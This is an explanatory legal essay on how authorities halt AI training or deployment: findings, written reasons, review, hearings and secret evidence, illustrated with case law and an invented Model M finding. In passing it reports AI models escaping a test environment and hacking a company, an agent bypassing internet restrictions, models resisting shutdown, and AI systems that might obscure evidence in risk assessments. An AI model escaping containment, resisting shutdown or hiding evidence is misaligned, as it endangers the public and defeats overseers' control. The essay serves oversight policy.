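# Reasons and Review for Orders That Halt AI Training or Deployment

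## What a halt order is and who can issue one

A halt order is a binding decision that a company must stop training an AI model, or must withdraw, suspend or restrict an AI system already in use. Governments have issued very few. In several of the best-known stops of 2026, companies chose to halt their own models, and the US order that took two leading models offline in June was an export-control measure. An authority that orders a halt usually has to act before it has all the facts, and the company knows the system better than anyone else. Aviation and drug regulators face the same difficulty, and administrative law (the rules on how public authorities make decisions) handles it mainly through procedure. The authority must record its findings and reasons, hear the company at some stage, and answer to a court or other body that can review the decision afterwards.

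### What a halt involves in practice

Training a large model means running computations on thousands of specialized processors for weeks or months. Each step slightly adjusts the numbers, called weights, that make up the model. Staff stop a training run by ending those computations. The weights saved so far remain, so the developer can resume the run later, abandon it, or delete everything.

A halt can cover only part of a company's training. In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. In this type of training, a model learns from scores on its own attempts at tasks. The largest planned run stayed on hold after the pause, while smaller training runs and evaluations continued, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two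 weeks* (2026) reported that the pause followed a July incident in which OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

A developer can be slow to stop a training run even when it controls every machine involved. On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI agent (a model that acts through software tools) got around the internet restrictions on its training run. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them with tools. Training resumed on October 1, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026),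 though OpenAI had decided not to resume training the model involved.

Withdrawing a deployed model is simplest when the developer runs it on its own servers and customers use it over the internet, because the developer can cut off their access. Once other people hold copies of the weights, an order against the developer does not reach those copies. Agents are even harder to stop. *The Law of Stop*, by the law professor Oren Perez (2026), lists six places where someone could interrupt a running agent: the model, the connections to outside tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the processors, and the power supply. Different firms often control these places. If the developer stops the model, instructions it has already issued may still go through, and if the customer cuts off one tool, the program may retry or find a substitute. Halting the agent at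 any of the six places does not recall messages already sent or reverse payments already made.

A decision-maker can sometimes choose a less intrusive measure, a step short of a full halt that might reduce the same risk. Examples include filtering dangerous requests, limiting who has access, and monitoring more closely. When the US road-safety regulator recalled two million Teslas in December 2023 over their Autosteer feature, the cars stayed on the road and received a software update that added driver alerts and restrictions.

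### Orders, requests and voluntary halts

A company must by law obey an order, but it can formally refuse an official request. A voluntary halt is one that a company imposes on its own model without a legal order. All three happened in the summer of 2026. In June the US Commerce Department directed Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to bar foreign nationals from two of them. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone. Around the same time, OpenAI delayed its GPT-5.6 model, under protest, at the government's request. Perez attributes the government's leverage to voluntary agreements with the developers. OpenAI's two-week training pause was voluntary.

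A statute may call an order a "request." Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization lets the head of any central government agency "request" an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body, but the recipient must comply unless there is good cause not to. The EU AI Act also provides for "requests" to providers of general-purpose models, which can be fined if they don't comply. Both are in effect orders, because the recipient has a legal duty to obey. A company can ask a court to set aside an order, but a non-binding request or a voluntary halt usually leaves no legal act to challenge.

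### Who decides, and the terms of the decision

The decision-maker may be a company, a regulator acting under a statute, or the political executive of a state.

Inside a company, people at several levels can be involved in the decision. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the result. Teams below the leadership handle urgent stops. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting a concern, and it expects its safety, security and research teams to pause the activity when a critical security boundary has probably failed.

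A regulator has only the powers its statute gives it, under the conditions the statute sets. California's motor-vehicle department used such a power in 2021 to suspend the driverless-testing permit of the robotaxi company Pony.ai. The political executive is a president or a government, together with the departments that answer to them. It often acts on national-security grounds, as the Commerce Department did in June 2026. The two can overlap, since a department under a minister may also administer an ordinary licensing statute.

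The terms used to examine these decisions are easiest to follow in an invented case, in which a regulator orders a company to withdraw a chatbot that helps users make a poison.

A finding is the regulator's statement that a particular fact or legal condition holds, such as that the chatbot gave usable instructions in 30 of 50 tests. It is an express finding if the regulator puts it in writing, and a boilerplate finding if the writing only repeats the legal test ("the system presents a serious risk") without saying what evidence satisfies it. The record is the material the regulator had when it decided, such as the test transcripts and the company's reply to them. Review is the later examination of the decision by a court, tribunal, board or outside evaluator. Anthropic sought review in 2026 after the US government designated it a supply-chain risk. Deference is the extent to which the reviewing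 body accepts the decision-maker's judgment instead of substituting its own. A deferential court asks whether a reasonable regulator could have thought 30 failures too many, while a court that shows no deference decides for itself whether 30 is too many.

If the regulator defends the order in court by citing a danger it didn't mention when it issued the order, it is offering after-the-fact reasons. The court can grant a stay, which suspends the order while the court examines the case. The order may also contain a resumption condition, which states what the company must show, and to whom, before the chatbot can return.

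Perez observes that under almost every AI law and standard, the knowledge that would justify a stop comes from the company whose system is in question. This makes the record weaker for AI than for railways and airlines. Those companies also supply most of the facts about their own safety, but their regulators have built independent ways to check those facts.

### How few legal powers exist

Perez surveyed forty instruments that specifically govern AI, including statutes and regulations from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, international texts, technical standards, and leading developers' safety policies. Only seven contain a binding requirement about interruption. Perez counted provisions that let a public authority order an interruption, or that required someone to carry out an interruption or build in the means to do so, but excluded measures against a single user.

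| Instrument | Who can or must act | Ground | What stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | Firms that supply or use the system; public authorities | Risk or non-compliance | Use of a system, or its availability on the market |
| California AI Transparency Act (2024) | The provider, within 96 hours | A licensee has disabled the system's capacity to label its output | That licensee's use |
| China, generative AI measures (2023) | The provider; regulators | Illegal content; refusal to correct, or serious circumstances | The content; the service |
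| China, human-like AI measures (2026) | The provider; regulators | A major security threat; refusal to correct a violation | The service |
| Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | Head of any central government agency | Imminent harm to life or body | The system |
| Korea, Framework Act on AI (in force 2026) | Minister of Science and ICT | Breach of the act's duties, after an investigation | The operator's provision of the system |
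| Vietnam, Law on AI (in force 2026) | Developer and provider; state agencies | A serious incident | The system, and its availability on the market |

Only the EU act, the older Korean act and the Vietnamese law cover a system while it is running, and under the EU act private firms control the running system. None of the seven fully specifies when operation may resume. The other thirty-three either do not mention halting or lack legal force. Those without legal force include the policies in which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind commit to delaying or withholding their own models in some circumstances.

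Seven in forty slightly overstates the scarcity, because thirteen of the forty instruments are US state statutes on companion chatbots. These all address much the same problem, and none includes a duty to end a conversation. Counting them as one instrument gives seven in twenty-eight. The finding for the United States is that no AI-specific law lets a public authority halt a running system. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would give the Secretary of Homeland Security that power, but Congress had not enacted it when Perez wrote in October.

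The survey also deliberately excludes general law, including vehicle codes and other rules for activities that existed before AI, as well as export-control law, which is not AI law. Authorities can therefore still stop some AI systems if they can use a power that legislators wrote for another purpose. That power has its own legal test, which may have little to do with whether the model is dangerous.

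### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez also tried to measure how often harmful AI systems are stopped, using the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of reported harms and near-harms maintained by the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative. Its May 2026 version held 1,480 incidents. Perez used 80 to develop the coding rules and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify the other 1,400. The models recorded what, if anything, had stopped the system and whether a stop had been feasible. Where they disagreed, Perez either decided the case personally or applied a procedure chosen before resolving the disagreements across the whole set. Perez removed 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

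Nothing stopped the system in 972 of the 1,213 incidents, about 80 percent. These include cases where the system was withdrawn after the harm was complete, which did not count as a stop. In 2016, for example, a security robot collided with a small child in a Silicon Valley shopping mall and resumed its patrol. The incident counted as "no stop" even though the mall docked its robots within days. Of the 241 stops, companies made 76, agencies and executives ordered 58, and courts ordered 41. Another 34 came from platforms or cloud providers cutting off the system, and 32 came from a technical cutoff inside it.

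Perez classified the 972 incidents without a stop by what was lacking. In 340, someone had the means to stop but did not use them. In the other 632, a means of stopping was possible but did not exist. The missing element was legal or institutional authority in 506 of these and technology in 126.

The 506 figure is the least reliable in the study. Sorting gaps into legal and technical required subtle judgment, and the two models agreed on the broader question of feasibility in only 60 percent of incidents, compared with 80 percent on what had stopped the system. When Perez rechecked 24 of the harder or higher-stakes cases on which both models had agreed, five needed correction. A coding rule matters more than these errors and disagreements. It automatically counted harms from AI-generated content that spreads through platforms, such as deepfakes, as legal gaps, on the ground that victims mainly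 lack a takedown duty and a remedy that works across borders.

Perez tested part of this convention by recoding the 78 cases in which it had settled a disagreement. The share of cases in which legal authority was the missing element falls from 80 percent to 77 percent if those 78 count as stops that were available but unused, and to 68 percent if they count as technical gaps. But both models also cited the convention in their own coding of 249 of the 506 cases that make up the original 80 percent. If all 249 counted as technical gaps, the legal share would fall to 257 of 632 cases, or about 41 percent. The convention is defensible, since a deepfake victim often needs a law more than a technical device, but the main result depends on accepting it.

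The database is skewed because it records publicly reported incidents, and a stop that quietly prevents harm seldom makes the news. It also covers deployed systems, so it offers no evidence about training runs. The pattern reverses for agents and other highly autonomous systems, which are at the center of the 2026 disputes. Among these, Perez counted 5 legal gaps and 30 technical ones. The study is decent evidence that deepfake tools, fraud and biased scoring systems often keep running because nobody has the authority to stop them, but much weaker evidence that the same is true of the most capable agents.

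### The two errors

Any procedure for halting AI has to weigh the risk of halting a safe system against the risk of failing to halt a dangerous one. Halting a safe system deprives users of a service and the company of income, and it can cause physical harm if a hospital or utility depends on the system. California's S.B. 1047, a bill the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

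The second error often becomes clear only afterward. OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report on the Hugging Face incident that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. A rule that requires confirmed harm before anyone acts makes this error more likely. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* warns that under such rules some incidents will reach the responsible authorities only after severe and irreversible damage.

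Even with simple machines, guarding against needless stops tends to increase the risk of failing to stop when necessary, and vice versa. Washington's transit authority once kept quiet about the emergency stop buttons on its escalators for fear that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. Perez recounts that it ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider. With AI, the balance between these risks depends largely on how much evidence a halt order requires and how long the procedure takes. A dangerous system may keep running while an authority hears the company and writes its findings, but an authority that skips those steps is more likely to misread a test or to stop more than the danger requires.

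## What the written decision has to contain

Written reasons allow a court to check whether a halt order was justified. Perez proposes that an authority issuing an emergency order against an AI system should state its reasons, identify the activity that must stop, and let the order expire after a short period unless it shows again that the halt is necessary. The authority should also set the conditions for resuming the activity and name who may certify that the company has met them. To test the decision, a reviewing body also needs to know which legal power the authority used, what prompted it to act, what evidence it had on both sides, and which less intrusive measures it rejected.

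### The parts of the decision

The decision must first name the legal power it relies on, because that power determines what the regulator must show. Under Article 83 of the EU AI Act, a national authority can restrict or recall a high-risk system over a persistent formal failing, such as missing technical documentation. Article 82 covers a system that complies with the act but still puts health, safety or fundamental rights at risk. A court needs to know which article the authority used to decide whether to look for missing paperwork or a dangerous system. If the authority names neither, the court cannot check whether it had the power to act. Some statutes also prescribe the findings officials must make, as 10 U.S.C. 3252 does for US defense officials who want to exclude a supplier.

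The triggering facts are the events that led the regulator to act, and they need not include the cause of those events. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 within days of the second fatal crash, before investigators had established the cause. If the order concerns a model in training, the regulator has to identify the saved version it tested and the date of the test, because the model's weights change at every step. Otherwise a reviewer cannot check whether the test result still applied to the model when the order took effect.

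The regulator should record who ran each test, how many attempts the model had, and how much confidence the result deserves. Much of the evidence will come from the developer, and in time from its models. Perez notes that Anthropic's safety policy anticipates a stage at which AI systems do much of the analysis behind a risk assessment and may be able to obscure evidence. A regulator that relies on a developer's figures should therefore explain how it checked them, so that a reviewer can tell measured results from guesses.

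The regulator also has to address evidence against a halt in its decision. When Anthropic contested the June 2026 order that barred foreign nationals from two of its models, it argued that the method of bypassing its safeguards was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable capabilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. A regulator may have good answers to such points, but unless it writes them down, a reviewer cannot check whether it weighed or overlooked the points.

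The decision has to explain why the regulator rejected each less intrusive measure, given the particular danger. A filter on dangerous requests, for example, does not reduce the danger from stolen weights, because a thief can run the model without the filter. Without these reasons, a reviewer cannot check whether the halt was necessary. The June halt ended after Anthropic trained a filter that blocked the bypass. Officials may have had good reason not to wait for a filter, since full access did not return until July 1. But the government has not published the directive, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials considered one.

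The written decision should name the training runs, models and copies that must stop. Otherwise, a reviewer cannot compare the breadth of the halt with the danger. After the Deepwater Horizon oil-rig blowout in 2010, the US Department of the Interior suspended deepwater drilling for six months. A federal district court blocked the suspension, calling it a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters," and faulted the department for assuming that every deepwater rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. A regulator would make a similar mistake if it halted all of a developer's training runs because one model failed a test.

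The order should also specify how to carry out the halt. When the FAA grounded the 737 MAX, it let aircraft already in the air continue to their next planned landing. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require a halted model's weights and operating data to be preserved.

An order's duration matters because evidence goes out of date. Under the US Clean Air Act, the environmental regulator can issue some emergency orders lasting up to sixty days without first going to court. The AI Kill Switch Act sets no time limit on orders. If an order has no end date and the regulator has not explained why, a reviewer cannot check whether the halt is outlasting the danger.

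The resumption conditions are harder to write, because the regulator may not yet know the remedy. After two battery incidents in January 2013, the FAA grounded the Boeing 787 until operators modified the battery system by an approved method. The FAA did not issue the detailed list of corrections for the 737 MAX until November 2020, twenty months after the grounding. Neither aircraft had to wait for the accident investigation to end before returning to service. A regulator that cannot yet name the remedy can still state which risk the company must remove and who will judge whether it has done so. If it does neither, a reviewer has no standard for checking a later refusal to lift the halt.

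### One finding, written twice

Suppose a statute lets a regulator halt a training run that presents "a serious and imminent risk to public safety" if no less intrusive measure is enough. A developer is training a model called M, and the regulator tests its ability to break into computer networks. The regulator could write this finding:

> Continued training of Model M presents a serious and imminent risk to public safety, and no less intrusive measure would be enough.

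This is a boilerplate finding. A court can see that the regulator asked itself the right legal question but cannot see how it reached the answer. The regulator could instead have written:

> On March 4 we tested the version of Model M saved on March 2. We gave it 40 attempts to take control of a simulated company network without human help, and it succeeded in 14 (35 percent). Our published threshold for a serious risk is 20 percent. Allowing for chance, the true rate plausibly lies between 22 and 50 percent. In the developer's test, the model succeeded in 6 of 40 attempts, but the developer allowed one hour per attempt and we allowed eight. We prefer our result because a real attacker would not give up after an hour. Our networks had no human defenders, so the rate against real companies is probably lower, but we do not know by how much. The risk is imminent because the model uses software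 tools during training, and on March 5 its isolation from the internet failed two of five checks. We rejected closer monitoring because the developer's staff typically took three hours to respond to our trial alerts, and half of the model's successful attacks took less than 40 minutes. We also rejected letting training continue while the isolation is repaired, because the developer told us that repairs would take ten days and that it could not rule out another failure in that time. The developer must stop training Model M for 30 days, but its other training runs may continue. It may resume training Model M sooner if an independent laboratory that we have approved confirms that the isolation passes all five checks.

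A reviewer can check each line of this finding, including the arithmetic. The range of 22 to 50 percent is a standard 95 percent confidence interval for 14 successes in 40 attempts, and all of it lies above the threshold. With 10 successes, the measured rate would be 25 percent, still above the threshold, but the interval would run from about 14 to 40 percent. The regulator could still order a halt, but it would have to explain why it was acting when the true rate might be below its threshold. The calculation also assumes that the attempts were independent. If the 40 simulated networks were near-copies of one another, the uncertainty would be larger.

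The longer finding gives the developer more to challenge. The developer could dispute the eight-hour limit, or ask why the halt should last 30 days if the repairs take ten. A court can resolve arguments like these. With the boilerplate version, the developer would have to guess what to rebut.

### The legal duties to give reasons

The best-known US provision is section 555(e) of the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 statute on how federal agencies make decisions. It applies only when an agency denies a written application, petition or other request. The agency must then give prompt notice with a brief statement of the grounds, unless it is affirming an earlier denial or the denial is self-explanatory. On this wording, the section does not cover a halt order that an agency issues on its own initiative, though it would cover the agency's refusal of a written request to lift the halt.

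Section 553 of the same act, as printed in govinfo's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees*, lets an agency issue a rule without public notice if it has good cause, but the agency must include its finding of good cause and brief reasons in the rule.

When an agency orders one company to halt, its more important duty to give reasons comes from case law. In *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court said that courts cannot review an agency's action without knowing the considerations behind it. The agency must therefore state its grounds clearly, even where the court will review them only lightly.

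Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires legal acts to state the reasons on which they are based. Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, on the right to good administration (Official Journal of the European Union, 2016), requires the EU's administration to give reasons for its decisions. Both duties would apply to the European Commission if it ordered a company to withdraw a general-purpose model.

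Article 41 does not bind national authorities, which can act against high-risk systems under the AI Act. But the legal scholar Inga Kawka finds that a general EU principle of good administration, including the right to a reasoned decision, still applies in national proceedings over fines. Article 18 of Regulation 2019/1020 also requires market-surveillance authorities to state the exact grounds for their measures.

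Under EU law, the detail required in a decision depends on the measure, the kind of reasons involved and the interest of the people affected in an explanation. *Staff Matters* (2026), a legal newsletter from the EU staff union Union Syndicale Bruxelles, explains that the reasoning must be clear enough for those people to understand the decision and for a court to review it. A decision can fail solely because its reasoning is inadequate. The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that deals with failing banks, lost a group of cases over banks' 2021 contributions to its crisis fund. By the Board's account, the EU's General Court found no flaw in the substance but held that the Board had not sufficiently explained how it set the fund's annual target.

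English common law has no general duty to give reasons. The House of Lords confirmed this in *Doody* (1993), but held that fairness required the Home Secretary to give prisoners serving life sentences reasons when setting their minimum terms. Judges consider how seriously the decision affects the person and whether that person could challenge it without knowing the reasons. In *Dover District Council v CPRE Kent* (2017), the UK Supreme Court accepted that fairness can also require reasons when councillors grant a controversial planning permission against their own officers' advice. Fairness would probably also require reasons for an order that shut down a company's main product. Often the statute that creates the power will require reasons anyway.

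### Reasons offered after the fact

*Chenery* is also the source of the American rule against after-the-fact reasons. While a utility holding company was seeking the Securities and Exchange Commission's required approval to reorganize, its managers bought 12,407 of its preferred shares. The Commission approved the final plan on condition that the managers surrender those shares at cost plus 4 percent interest, while other preferred shareholders received stock in the new company. The Commission found no fraud, and relied on rules that it believed courts had established for people in positions of trust.

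The U.S. Supreme Court held that the courts had established no such rule. The Commission then defended the order on a different ground, saying its long experience with reorganizations had taught it that managers control the timing and hold a strategic advantage. The Court accepted that the Commission had broad power to deal with such abuses, but the Commission had not relied on that experience when it made the order. The Court would not uphold the order "merely because findings might have been made" that would justify it, and sent the case back to the Commission.

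Appeal courts often uphold a lower court that reached the right result for the wrong reason, since sending the case back would waste time. The Court treated agencies differently because Congress had entrusted the policy judgment to them. A judge who upheld an agency's order on a ground the agency had never adopted would be making that judgment instead. The law professor Kevin Stack argues in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* that the rule stems from the constitutional limits on delegating power to agencies, not just from distrust of agency lawyers.

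Under this rule, a US agency that halted Model M's training run over concerns about hacking could not defend the order in court by citing a later test of the model's knowledge of biology. To rely on that test, the agency would have to make a new decision.

Three of the seven justices who took part in *Chenery* dissented. Justice Hugo Black thought the Commission's grounds were clear enough and warned that demands for detailed findings could bog agencies down in "a quagmire of minutiae." He also warned that judges could use such demands to impose their own policy views while appearing only to criticize the drafting. The risk of bogging agencies down is especially serious when a halt is urgent. But the majority did not ask for "artistic refinement," and the longer finding on Model M is less than a page long.

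The European Court of Justice was similarly strict in *PB v SRB*, decided on January 29, 2026. The Single Resolution Board had left an employee off a list of staff moving to a higher grade without giving any individual reason. The General Court let the Board explain its decision during the litigation, reasoning that the employee could have inferred the reason from a committee's opinion. The Court of Justice reversed that ruling and annulled the Board's decision.

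According to Union Syndicale Bruxelles, an EU body that gave no reasons cannot fix the defect by producing them in court. A decision can count as giving no reasons even if it contains some explanation, when that explanation is contradictory, unintelligible or too incomplete for the recipient to follow. The boilerplate finding on Model M might well count as giving no reasons.

If the reasons are merely inadequate, the body can add to them in court only in exceptional cases. It must already have communicated its main reasons clearly, and the other side must have a real chance to respond. The Court's example was a recruitment competition with too many candidates for the institution to give each one full reasons in time. An urgent halt order has only one or a few recipients but may leave equally little time, and the judgment does not settle whether urgency alone would justify adding reasons later.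 In its newsletter, the union expects the ruling to apply wherever EU bodies have wide discretion. That seems likely, though a staff union has an interest in reading the judgment broadly.

English courts are somewhat more flexible. In the leading case, *Ermakov* (1995), a London council had refused to rehouse a homeless family. A housing officer later swore that the real reason differed from the one in the decision letter, and the Court of Appeal quashed the decision. Judges may accept later evidence that clarifies the original reasons, but they accept evidence that changes those reasons only in exceptional cases. The regulator in the Model M case could therefore explain to an English court how it calculated the range of 22 to 50 percent, but would find it much harder to rely on a danger that its written decision had not mentioned.

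### Evidence that is too dangerous to publish

Transcripts of Model M's 14 successful attacks could serve as instructions for breaking into real networks. The regulator can put them in a confidential annex, along with the prompts and the weaknesses that the model exploited, and publish a summary of the rest. The summary can usually include the type of capability, the number of attempts, the threshold, the result and its uncertainty, and the reasons for rejecting other measures. Sometimes even the result is sensitive, since thieves could learn from a high success rate which weights are worth stealing. Other details become safe to publish later, such as a method of bypassing safeguards that the developer has since blocked.

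The developer should normally see the annex. Its own model produced the transcripts, so sharing them with it spreads little new knowledge. Disclosure is a harder question when the evidence comes from an intelligence agency or a competitor, because the regulator may want to withhold it from the developer as well, and the developer cannot rebut evidence it has not seen.

The German bank Landesbank Baden-Württemberg challenged a Single Resolution Board decision that had calculated its contribution partly from other banks' confidential data. The EU Court of Justice held that the Board had to balance its duty to give reasons against those banks' business secrets. But the Board could not interpret secrecy so broadly that the duty lost its essence, according to a summary published by IEU Monitoring. The Board has acknowledged that the Court annulled its decision for inadequate reasoning.

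The European Court of Justice's *Protectus* (2024) concerned a company that lost its clearance to handle classified information because of evidence it was not allowed to see. Under that judgment, an authority can withhold only what is strictly necessary, a court must be able to examine the secret material, and the company must learn at least the essence of the grounds. eucrim's *Comparative Study on Access to Classified Data in National Security-Related Immigration Cases* describes the same minimum for foreign nationals refused entry or residence on security grounds. For Model M, the essence might be that the model broke into simulated networks more often than the threshold allowed and that its isolation from the internet had failed; a reference to "national security" alone would not be enough.

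A public summary can mislead, and readers without the annex cannot tell when it does. The reviewing body should therefore check the summary against the annex and confirm that it is fair. Perez argues that a developer should not be able to avoid scrutiny just by labeling material sensitive. The same should apply to a regulator, which might otherwise put a weak test result in the annex and publish only its conclusion.

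## Hearing the developer before or after the halt takes effect

A regulator can hear the developer before or after a halt order takes effect. A developer heard first may be able to show that a test result came from a faulty setup, that a filter would remove the danger, or that hospitals depend on the model. Halting first ends the danger sooner, but a mistaken halt then lasts until someone corrects it. Perez cites an Axios report that Anthropic got 90 minutes in June 2026 to take down one of the two models that the export-control directive covered, which left the company almost no time to respond.

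A hearing can be an exchange of letters and need not resemble a trial. A developer that has seen the regulator's test results could often respond to them within a day or two. Much of the law on this question concerns what the exchange must include and when a regulator may impose a halt without holding it first.

### The *Mathews* test

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the federal government from taking anyone's life, liberty or property without "due process of law." American courts decide how much process is required, and when, using a test from the Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). A state agency had tentatively concluded that George Eldridge, who received federal disability benefits, was no longer disabled. It told him so by letter and offered him time to send more evidence. He wrote back disputing part of the medical description. The payments stopped, and he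 sued, arguing that the government should have held an evidentiary hearing first.

The Court weighed three factors:

1. the private interest that the government's action affects;
2. the risk that the existing procedure will produce a mistake, and how much an additional safeguard would probably reduce that risk;
3. the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of the additional safeguard.

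Eldridge lost by six votes to two. In 1970 the Court had required a hearing before welfare payments were cut off. It reasoned that wrongly losing disability benefits would usually do less harm, because those benefits do not depend on financial need. Decisions about disability also rest mainly on doctors' reports, which a claimant can answer in writing. Eldridge had access to the agency's evidence, knew its reasons and could respond before the payments stopped. A full hearing was available later, with back payments for anyone who won.

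A developer facing a halt order has a stronger claim than Eldridge on the first factor. It may lose customers as well as income, and it would get nothing like back payments, because the Administrative Procedure Act does not let companies recover damages from the government for an unlawful order. Justice William Brennan pointed out in dissent that even back payments can come too late, since Eldridge's family had lost its home to foreclosure and its furniture to repossession. A small AI company could likewise fail during a halt that a court later found unlawful.

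The second factor is harder to apply. Test results are documents, like medical reports, so written replies may be enough. But experts disagree more about what an AI test proves than doctors do about a routine examination, which makes the developer's reply more valuable. On the third factor, the government's main concern in *Mathews* was the expense of holding many hearings, whereas with a dangerous AI system its main concern is the harm that might occur during even one hearing. The Court did not say how much weight each factor should get, so two judges could apply the test to the same halt and disagree.

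### Notice, evidence and a chance to reply

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that hears many challenges to government agencies, has set more definite requirements in three national-security cases. In each, the government imposed a serious penalty without first showing the target its evidence, though none involved an AI halt.

The earliest case, *National Council of Resistance of Iran v. Department of State* (2001), concerned two groups that the Secretary of State had designated together as a foreign terrorist organization. The court held that once the Secretary had tentatively decided to designate them, she had to notify them, disclose the unclassified material she planned to use, and let them answer it at least in writing. She had to do all this before the designation unless she showed a "particularized need" to do so afterward.

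In *Ralls v CFIUS* (2014), the D.C. Circuit applied these requirements to an order by the President. Ralls, an American company with two Chinese owners, had bought four companies developing wind farms in Oregon. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of senior officials, found that the purchase threatened national security. It temporarily restricted Ralls's access to the sites and stopped construction, and the President then ordered Ralls to sell. The statute gave CFIUS 30 days for a first review and up to 45 more for an investigation, and gave the President another 15 to decide.

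Ralls had presented evidence to CFIUS during this process, but it had never seen the government's evidence. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2014) quotes the court's conclusion that this was "plainly not enough to satisfy due process," because Ralls could not address concerns it did not know about. In the Model M example, the regulator had asked the developer how long repairs would take. By the same reasoning, those conversations would not count as a hearing unless the regulator had also shown the developer its test results.

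Under the *Ralls* ruling, the government could still keep classified evidence secret, as a summary on JD Supra explains, and possibly some unclassified material under executive privilege, which protects certain internal communications of the executive branch. The court could review the procedure, but the statute barred courts from reviewing the President's findings. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis, Ralls therefore could not contest the conclusion that its purchase threatened national security. After the ruling, the government handed over a large amount of unclassified evidence and claimed privilege over parts of only two documents, Mondaq reports. This suggests it could have disclosed most of its unclassified case earlier.

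The third case is *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense*, which the D.C. Circuit decided on August 18, 2026. Hesai makes lidar, the laser sensors that many self-driving cars use to measure distances. In January 2024 the Secretary of Defense put Hesai on a list of "Chinese military companies," which barred it from certain government contracts and funding. In October, after Hesai had sued, the Secretary withdrew the listing and immediately issued a new one with additional grounds and evidence. Hesai saw the new grounds and evidence only after the second listing was final.

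The statute did not mention notice or a right to respond. The court held that the Constitution required both, because the listing damaged Hesai's reputation and removed its legal right to compete for contracts. An order to stop training or withdraw a model would affect a developer's property and business more directly. A US court would therefore probably expect at least as much procedure, unless the government showed urgency.

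The Secretary argued that advance notice might let companies hide their ties to foreign governments, for example by moving assets into new entities. The court accepted that this risk could justify delaying notice in some cases but found no specific explanation of how it applied to Hesai, a publicly traded company that already knew the government was considering it for the list. The court contrasted Hesai's situation with a 1974 Supreme Court case in which officials seized a yacht without warning because the owner could have sailed it away, hidden it or destroyed it.

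A regulator could make a similar argument about AI in some cases. A developer that learned of a planned halt could copy the weights to servers abroad or release them publicly. The AI system itself may also be a reason for secrecy. Perez points to experiments in which AI models resisted shutdown, and an agent with access to its developer's email might read the notice. The regulator would still need evidence about the particular developer or model. For Model M, the failed isolation checks and the speed of the attacks are such evidence, while a general statement that AI moves fast would resemble the argument that failed in *Hesai*. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California reached a similar conclusion about urgency in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), where it held that the government had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk without first giving it the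 process it was due.

The government also argued that the lack of a hearing made no difference, because Hesai had not identified any evidence that would have changed the result. The D.C. Circuit rejected this argument too. Hesai had never had the chance to tailor its reply to the government's case, and the court would not assume that such a reply would have failed.

But the court left the listing in force while it sent the matter back for the Secretary to provide the missing procedure, as it had done with the terrorist designation in 2001. A developer that won in the same way could still have to keep its model offline while the government provided the missing procedure.

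### Secret evidence in the EU

All three American decisions guarantee access only to unclassified evidence. If the case for a halt came entirely from intelligence sources, the developer might learn very little. EU courts give more protection, largely because of two judgments about the Saudi businessman Yassin Abdullah Kadi. The United Nations Security Council had put Kadi on a list of people associated with al-Qaeda, so the EU froze his assets.

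In the first judgment, in 2008, the European Court of Justice accepted that the EU could freeze assets without warning, since a warning would let the owner move the money. But the Court held that the EU had to give its grounds when it froze the assets or as soon as possible afterwards, and give the owner a chance to respond. The EU had done neither, so the Court annulled the measure against Kadi but kept it in force for up to three months to let the EU correct the procedure.

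The EU sent Kadi a short summary of reasons and kept the freeze. In the second judgment, in 2013, the Court held that the need for surprise excuses the lack of a hearing before the first listing, but not before a decision to keep someone on the list. Before that later decision, the EU must disclose the evidence it relies on and consider the person's reply. As in the later *Protectus* case, secrecy can justify withholding some of that evidence from the person but not from the judges. If the authority refuses to show the judges the withheld evidence, they must decide on the disclosed material alone. At least one of the stated reasons must have a sufficiently solid factual basis. Kadi won because none of the reasons given against him did.

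The two judgments suggest that an authority relying on secret evidence could halt an AI system at once, disclose the essence of its grounds soon afterwards, and hear the developer before extending the halt. Similarly, EU product law normally gives companies at least ten working days to respond before a restriction, but lets authorities act before hearing them in urgent cases.

### When halting first costs less

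A simple calculation can help show when halting first makes sense. It is only an illustration, and the figures are invented.

Let *p* be the chance that the danger is real. Let *H* be the harm from each day of waiting if it is real, and *C* the cost of each day of a halt if it is not. Waiting for a day then costs *pH* on average, while halting for a day costs (1 − *p*)*C*. Halting first is better when

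*pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which is the same as *p* > *C*/(*C* + *H*).

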